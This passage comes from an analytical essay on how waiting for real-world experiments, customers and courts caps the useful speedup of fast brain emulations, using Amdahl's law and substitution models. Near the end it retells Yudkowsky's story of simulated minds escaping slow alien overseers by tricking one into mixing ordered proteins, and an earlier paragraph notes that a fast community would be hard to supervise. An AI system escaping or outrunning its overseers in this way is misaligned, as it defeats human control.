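Needing particular people is a good reason when each person has a different skill. A firm translating a book into 256 languages could not replace 256 translators with 16 fast ones who each knew a single language. The reason is weaker when workers are interchangeable, and the critic's plan then looks cheaper. Hanson's reply also concerns work more than friendship. He expects many teams to start together, almost never break up and socialise mostly among themselves. Such a team could get all the company it wanted from its own members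 and still depend on slower people for its income.

### What a fast community would outrun

Suppose a software firm whose programmers run at s = 1000 gives human customers a week to try a new program. The programmers wait 19 subjective years for the comments. They could test the program on copies of themselves, but the copies would already know how it works, so they would be poor substitutes for customers. Over time the firm might prefer to sell to other fast emulations, who could send comments while the programmers still remembered writing the program.

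Human courts would be even less useful. At s = 1000, a lawsuit that lasts a year takes a thousand subjective years, which is longer than the few subjective centuries within which Hanson expects emulations to become uncompetitive and retire. A fast community would need its own judges running at the same speed. In a dispute with an outsider, the fast side could spend a subjective month preparing each answer and still file it within 45 minutes of real time.

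Outsiders might also find it hard to supervise such a community. In the studies that Karasinski and colleagues review, mission controllers said that delays made it harder to assert themselves with the crew, and some described having to catch up on what the crew had already done. Crews in HERA, a NASA habitat for simulated missions, ignored messages that were outdated or irrelevant to their current task. These crews had agreed to follow a mission plan, but a fast community might never have agreed to one.

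News from outside would arrive very slowly. A daily newspaper would appear once every 2.7 subjective years, and a six-week election campaign would last more than a century. Members could follow these events without much effort, but for most of their lives nothing outside would seem to change.

Friendships would probably suffer most, since an emulation would wait 19 subjective years between calls from a friend who phones every Sunday. Crews with long communication delays missed hearing their families' voices, and they treasured recordings of them. Some of the people Karasinski and colleagues interviewed described severe loneliness, though isolation also brought crews closer together. None of the studies reviewed had measured how connected crews felt to their families.

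Being cut off isn't always unpleasant. *Team performance in space crews* (Larson, Wojcik and colleagues, 2019) describes a 105-day Mars simulation in Moscow in which six men had little independence for ten weeks, then controlled most of their own schedule for five weeks with delayed communication. The crew's mood improved, while mission control reported more anxiety and confusion. Because the independence and the delay began together, it is unclear which of them raised the crew's mood.

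Larson and colleagues studied four four-person crews that each spent 30 days in the HERA habitat. The crews got better at a hands-on task and at discussing ethical dilemmas together, but worse at thinking of new uses for everyday objects and at ranking survival equipment. A fast community might likewise learn to work together smoothly while running short of new ideas. The evidence is thin, because the study had no comparison group outside the habitat and the crews had gone 24 hours without sleep six days before the last test. A crew of four also has far fewer sources of new ideas than a city of emulations would.

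A large community would be less likely to stagnate and more likely to drift away from everyone else. After one clock year at s = 1000, it would have a thousand subjective years of history. Most English speakers cannot read English from a thousand years ago without training. Emulations might change their language more slowly, because they live longer and could listen to old recordings, but a human who rejoined them after a clock year would probably not understand most of their references.

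## How far real-time contact caps the useful speedup

An emulated engineer running at a speed factor of s = 1000 cannot finish a project a thousand times faster if part of the work is waiting for a factory or a customer. The useful speedup, meaning how many times faster the whole project is finished, may be a small fraction of s. Under some simplifying assumptions, it depends only on s and the share of the project that has to happen in real time.

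### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes a time T at human speed. Its real-time share, f, is the fraction of T that nobody can accelerate or overlap with other work, such as the time cells need to grow. The remaining fraction, 1 − f, is thinking, reading, writing and anything else that runs as fast as the brain does. Raising the speed to s divides the thinking time by s and leaves the waiting time as it was, so the project now takes

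f × T + (1 − f) × T / s.

Dividing the old duration by the new one gives

useful speedup = 1 / (f + (1 − f) / s).

Computer designers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. As s grows, the thinking time approaches zero and the speedup approaches 1 / f.

| Real-time share | s = 5 | s = 1000 | s = 1,000,000 | Ceiling |
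|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 9.9 | Just under 10 | 10 |
| 1% | 4.8 | 91 | Just under 100 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 5.0 | 500 | 999 | 1,000 |

When the brain runs at s = 5, a project with a real-time share f of 1% finishes almost five times faster, so the waits hardly matter. They matter a great deal at s = 1000, where, if f is 10%, making the brain another thousand times faster shortens the project by less than 1%.

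Thinking and waiting take equal time when (1 − f) / s = f, which means

s = (1 − f) / f.

At that speed, the project takes 2f × T, so the speedup is half the ceiling. This half-ceiling speed is 1 for a real-time share of 50%, 9 for 10%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. Doubling the speed from there shortens the project by a quarter, and doubling it again shortens the new duration by a sixth. The bee experiment on BrainScaleS-2 ran almost exactly at its half-ceiling speed, so a chip with s = 1000 gave an effective speedup factor of only about 500.

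Running an emulation far above the half-ceiling speed need not waste much computing time if the operator pauses it while it waits and gives the hardware other work.

### A proof, a program and a drug

Measured real-time shares for whole projects are hard to find. The durations in these three examples are assumptions unless credited to a source.

Suppose a mathematician needs two years to prove a theorem, including one week of waiting for human colleagues to answer questions. An emulation at s = 1000 would wait the same week but do the remaining 103 weeks of work in about 17 hours, for an overall speedup of 94. If the proof must also spend a year with a journal's human referees before it counts as finished, the real-time share rises from 1% to 34% and the speedup falls to 2.9. Emulated referees, or a program that checks formal proofs, would remove most of that delay.

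The software project takes 26 weeks. Programmers spend 20 of them designing, writing and debugging, two waiting for the computer to compile and test the program, and four waiting for human customers to try it. At s = 1000 the project takes just over six weeks, a speedup of 4.3. If emulations at the same speed replaced the human customers, their trial would last 40 minutes and the speedup would be about 13. If splitting the compiling and testing among ten times as many machines then made it ten times faster, the project would take a day and a half and the speedup would be about 116.

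*CCSS* gives a figure of over 24% for circuit simulation, which can serve as the real-time share for chip design. If the simulator got no faster and the designers had nothing else to do while it ran, they could finish at most about four times as fast.

The drug takes ten years to go from first idea to approval, and only one of those years is spent thinking. Laboratory and animal experiments, clinical trials and official review take the other nine.

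| Project | Thinking | Real-time contact | Real-time share | Speedup at s = 5 | Speedup at s = 1000 | Half-ceiling speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | 103 weeks | 1 week | 1% | 4.8 | 94 | 103 |
| Program | 20 weeks | 6 weeks | 23% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Drug | 1 year | 9 years | 90% | 1.09 | 1.11 | 0.11 |

The half-ceiling speed for the drug is about a ninth of human speed, so ordinary researchers are already well past the point where thinking faster helps much. Shortening the trials would help more. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay on what advanced AI could achieve, Dario Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because many drugs barely work, and only a huge study can detect a small benefit. He notes that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks a very effective drug could take about a year from start to finish.

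Suppose better drugs cut the nine years of real-time contact in the example to one. The project would take two years at human speed and one year and nine hours at s = 1000. The shorter trials would make the project five times faster, and the faster brain would then almost double that speedup.

### Waits that nobody notices

A researcher's diary would give too low a value of f, because people don't notice waiting that overlaps with dinner and sleep. For example, a biologist might work for eight hours and leave cells in an incubator for the next sixteen. At s = 1000, an emulation of the biologist would finish an eight-hour sleep in 29 seconds, but the cells would still need sixteen hours. The real-time share of that day is two thirds, so the emulation could get through it at most 1.5 times faster.

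Very short waits are easy to miss too. Suppose a programmer waits one second for software to respond, 200 times in an eight-hour day. Those waits take up 0.7% of the day, enough to limit the speedup to 144. At s = 1000, each one lasts nearly 17 subjective minutes, so an emulated office worker would need faster software to benefit fully from that speed.

### Thinking more to experiment less

Amdahl's law also assumes that a faster researcher follows the same plan as a slower one. This is often a bad assumption, because a researcher with more time to think can choose better experiments.

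A project might need 90 weeks of thinking and ten one-week experiments that must be done in order. A human would finish it in 100 weeks, and an emulation running at s = 1000 would finish it in 10.09. If ten times as much thinking cut the number of experiments to five, the emulation would spend 900 subjective weeks thinking, which takes 0.9 weeks of clock time, and finish after 5.9 weeks. That is about 17 times faster than a human following the original plan, even though the speedup on that plan is capped at 10. A human following the new plan would need over 17 years.

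If finishing early is all that matters, then at s times real-time speed it is worth thinking for up to s subjective weeks to avoid a week-long experiment. At s = 1000, that is 19 years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, Forethought, 2025) takes this reasoning much further for AI systems, suggesting that if experiments become the bottleneck, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research labour on designing them and analysing the results.

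The gain depends on whether the thinking removes an experiment. In nineteen years, a chemist might notice that two planned tests would answer the same question. But the chemist might still not know whether a new compound damages the liver, if nothing already known bears on it.

### Finishing sooner and finishing more

An emulation can also work on other projects while it waits. If a project needs 90 weeks of thinking at human speed and 10 weeks of waiting, the thinking takes about 15 hours at s = 1000. During the ten-week wait, the emulation could do the thinking for 111 more such projects. If it started them one after another, one would finish about every 15 hours. A human who overlapped projects in the same way would finish one every 90 weeks, so the emulation would complete 1000 times as many per year, the full value of s.

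Each of those projects still takes ten weeks. The real-time share limits how soon each result arrives, but not how many arrive each year, as long as the emulation has enough independent projects and laboratories to run about 111 experiments at once.

A thousand copies of the same emulation at s = 1 could complete as many projects per year, but they would need a thousand times as much memory and each project would take nearly two years. High speed is therefore most useful when somebody needs one result soon, or when projects depend on one another. If each of twenty discoveries depends on the one before it and needs ten weeks of experiments, the series takes at least 200 weeks, no matter how many researchers there are or how fast they think.

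How much research consists of such chains is an open question. Amodei thinks many major discoveries in biology, perhaps most, are independent enough for researchers to work on them in parallel.

### When thought and experiment can replace each other

Economists use a formula that allows for partial replacement of one input by another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI companies, where the two inputs are researchers' labour and the computing power they use for experiments. For an emulated scientist, let L be the amount of thinking done per clock year and E the number of experiments per clock year, both relative to a human at s = 1. The amount of research done per year is then

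F = (γ × E^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1)).

The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how important experiments are. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If thinking becomes 1% cheaper relative to experiments, a laboratory that minimizes its costs will raise its ratio of thinking to experiments by about σ%. When σ is 0, research needs the two in fixed proportions, much as a car factory needs one steering wheel per car. When σ is very large, either can replace the other. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes E^γ × L^(1 − γ).

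For example, set γ to 0.1, keep the number of experiments at its human level and let L equal s. The table gives the research done per clock year, as a multiple of what a human would do:

| Elasticity σ | s = 5 | s = 1000 | s = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 4.3 | 501 | 251,000 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 816 | 810,000 |

The row for σ = 0.5 has the same numbers as Amdahl's law for f = 10% because at σ = 0.5 all the exponents equal −1 and the formula becomes 1 / (γ + (1 − γ) / s). Amdahl's law is therefore a special case of the formula. The research speedup has a ceiling whenever σ is below 1, and none when σ is 1 or more.

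At s = 5, raising σ from 0.5 to 2 increases the useful speedup only from 3.6 to 4.5, so anyone planning for hardware like today's can nearly ignore the value of σ. At s = 1000, the same change increases the useful speedup from 10 to over 800.

All these figures assume the laboratory stays the same size. If its owner also paid for a thousand times as many experiments, research would rise a thousandfold at any value of σ, as with the staggered projects.

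### The dispute over thought without experiment

*Thinkism* (2008), by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, is named for the idea that enough intelligence can solve problems by thought alone. Kelly imagines that a machine smarter than any human appears in 2045, and he expects "not much" to happen the next day. He argues that the machine could read everything biologists have published and still not know how cells age, because biologists haven't collected enough of the right data and experiments on living things take days, months or years. The machine could simulate a cell faster than real time, but somebody would have to check the simulation against real cells, which would still live at their normal speed.

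Kelly gives no estimate of the real-time share, and he accepts that such a machine could accelerate science. His argument counts against an overnight transformation but is consistent with a useful tenfold or even hundredfold speedup. He goes too far in claiming that physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new without a particle collider, because physicists sometimes find new results in old data. Amodei makes the milder point that physicists have plenty of theories and too little data to choose between them.

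A few months earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky had published *That Alien Message* (2008), a story about how much clever people could learn from very little data. In the story, the stars begin to flicker, sending one bit per second to an Earth where the average IQ is 140. The flickering stops after about seven weeks and 4.2 million bits. After ten years of analysis, people have two leading theories, one of which is that the bits depict objects in five-dimensional space. A second message confirms that theory, and the fifth message looks almost exactly as the physicists expect.

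Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his senses very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. But considering a hypothesis takes less evidence than establishing it, and he accepts that one more bit of data cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability.

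Picking one of 1,000 equally likely answers takes about ten yes-or-no results. The biologist searching 1,000 doses one test at a time already needs only ten tests, so more thought could not reduce the number unless it gave a reason to favour some doses in advance. A test that recorded the activity of every gene in the cells could reduce it, because each result would supply far more than one bit.

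In the story, the humans find that they live inside a simulation run by slow-witted aliens. They escape by ordering the equivalent of proteins from the aliens' laboratories and tricking an alien into mixing the vials that arrive in the mail. The escape takes three alien days, or half a billion human years, so the humans live about 60 billion times faster. Learning the aliens' psychology and getting into their computer network takes about 35 alien minutes. Nearly all the remaining time presumably goes on laboratory work, deliveries and building the first machines, which happen at the aliens' pace.

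*Thinkism* quotes a very similar plan from an essay by believers in a coming technological "Singularity", in which an AI solves protein folding in a few hours and receives the proteins by courier two days later. Kelly doubts whether a plan based on so few experiments would work. Yudkowsky's plan works the first time, but it is part of a story he wrote, so its success isn't evidence that such a plan would work in reality.

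Since then AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Forethought says this was in some ways equivalent to millions of researcher-years of experiments. That counts against the strictest reading of Kelly's argument. But AlphaFold could only make these predictions after learning from structures that laboratories had measured over about half a century.

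Hanson expects owners to use fast emulations mainly for projects that are mostly thinking and for races against competitors, and he grants that other things may limit how long a project takes. On this view, each owner can compare the real-time share of a project with the price of running faster, so nobody needs a single value of f for the whole economy.

Real-time contact could still undermine his case for s = 1000, which depends partly on the economy doubling every few weeks. If building factories and testing products kept the doubling time at a year, s = 100 would be enough to fit a subjective century into each doubling.

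Amodei asks how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon, which he calls the question of marginal returns to intelligence. He lists several things that can hold intelligence back, including the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, and laws and customs. He guesses that AI could produce 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one, because experiments have an unavoidable delay and researchers have to repeat them some minimum number of times. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speedup implies a real-time share of at most 10% for biology as a whole, and a hundredfold speedup would require 1% or less.

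His main evidence is that a few researchers make many of the big discoveries, often with modest resources, and that some discoveries could have come much earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. This suggests that good ideas were scarce, but hindsight exaggerates the effect, because nobody in the 1980s could tell which of thousands of curiosities would prove useful.

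Amodei also heads Anthropic, a company that sells AI systems. The systems he has in mind are smarter than Nobel Prize winners and 10 to 100 times faster than humans, whereas an emulated biologist at s = 1000 would be faster but no smarter than before. His points about slow cells and repeated experiments apply equally to emulations, but his estimate of a tenfold gain does not, because part of that gain comes from greater intelligence.

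He expects the real-time share to fall over time. For instance, researchers might learn to get from cells in a dish what they now get from live animals. In the formula above, that would mean a smaller γ or more experiments per year. Emulations could presumably help develop such methods, but would have to wait for the experiments that showed the methods worked.

### Estimates from AI research

The best attempts to measure how much experiments limit research concern companies that develop AI. An experiment at these companies usually means training a model on many processors, so the main constraint is computing power.

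Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 annual observations, each covering one company. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If the companies responded by buying much more computing per employee, computing and labor would appear to be good substitutes.

The estimate of σ depends on what counts as an input. When Whitfill and Wu treated computing power itself as the input, they estimated σ at 2.58, which means that researchers and computing can easily replace each other. They then counted only experiments nearly as large as the company's biggest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even as each calculation got cheaper. With this input, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically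 indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra thought adds nothing without extra experiments.

Both estimates rest on weak data. The companies don't publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what they used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio was different but constant, the estimates wouldn't be affected, but if it changed over the years, either could be wrong. The second estimate is especially vulnerable, because assuming a fixed ratio amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. Whitfill and Wu urge caution and do not say which estimate is right.

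The distinction between the two versions applies to emulations better than the numbers do. A chemist who can learn what they need from tests in tiny channels is like a company that can learn from small models, while one who has to confirm every result in a full-size reactor is like a company that needs a large training run each time. AI companies can also buy more computing, but drug researchers can't buy mice that grow faster. σ is probably lower for an emulated drug researcher than for an AI company, while for an emulated programmer it may be similar.

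Forethought's simple model implies that AI research effort would have to grow about a thousandfold over ten years to produce a century's worth of technological progress. Forethought assumes that the slowdown from physical experiments and equipment raises this requirement by a single rough factor of ten, to ten thousandfold. It expects AI research effort to grow at least ten millionfold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, and concludes that a century of progress in ten years is more likely than not.

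The factor of ten is an assumption, and it only makes sense if σ is fairly high. With σ = 1, γ = 0.25 and the number of experiments held constant, ten thousand times as much thought produces a thousand times as much research. With σ = 0.5 and the same γ, no amount of thought could produce more than four times as much research. Adding experiments would raise that limit, and Forethought expects society to invest heavily in them, at first with human labour and later with robots.

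Forethought also argues that slow fields need not hold back the average rate of progress. Even if medicine and particle physics made no progress, mathematics and computer science could advance enough to make up for them. This would apply to a whole society of emulations, but it would not help someone waiting for a particular medicine. Forethought's argument that developers could optimise AI systems for research hardly applies to emulations, since they are copies of existing brains.

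In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI systems that help to improve AI could keep progress accelerating without any growth in human labour or computing. They calculate that this would happen only if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of what AI models can do, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and they think it has been increasing. The 9% figure is shaky because it comes from engineers' reports of their own productivity.

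They treat computing for experiments as one of several possible bottlenecks and describe the findings of Whitfill and Wu, who co-wrote the paper, as inconclusive. Their thresholds have no direct meaning for an emulation, which doesn't get cleverer when it runs faster. But one of their examples has the same structure as Amdahl's law. If an AI system needs two processes and its total computing is the sum of what each uses, improving only one of them brings rapid progress at first, which stalls when the other uses nearly all the computing.

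*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also models AI research, but leaves out experimental bottlenecks. It does include another limit, which economists call stepping on toes. Researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the rate of progress. A single emulation running twice as fast should duplicate less work than two emulations running side by side, because it knows what it has already tried.

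Cunningham and colleagues suggest learning more about σ by simply asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice as much computing, and with both. The answers would be of little use for predicting the effects of very fast minds. With γ at 0.1, doubling the amount of thought raises research by a factor of 1.82 if σ is 0.5 and by 1.88 if σ is 2, a difference far too small for any manager to judge. A hundredfold increase would raise research by a factor of 9 if σ is 0.5 and 83 if σ is 2. No company could multiply its human staff by a hundred for an experiment, but Cunningham and colleagues also propose giving teams randomised amounts of AI labour, which would be much easier to increase on that scale.
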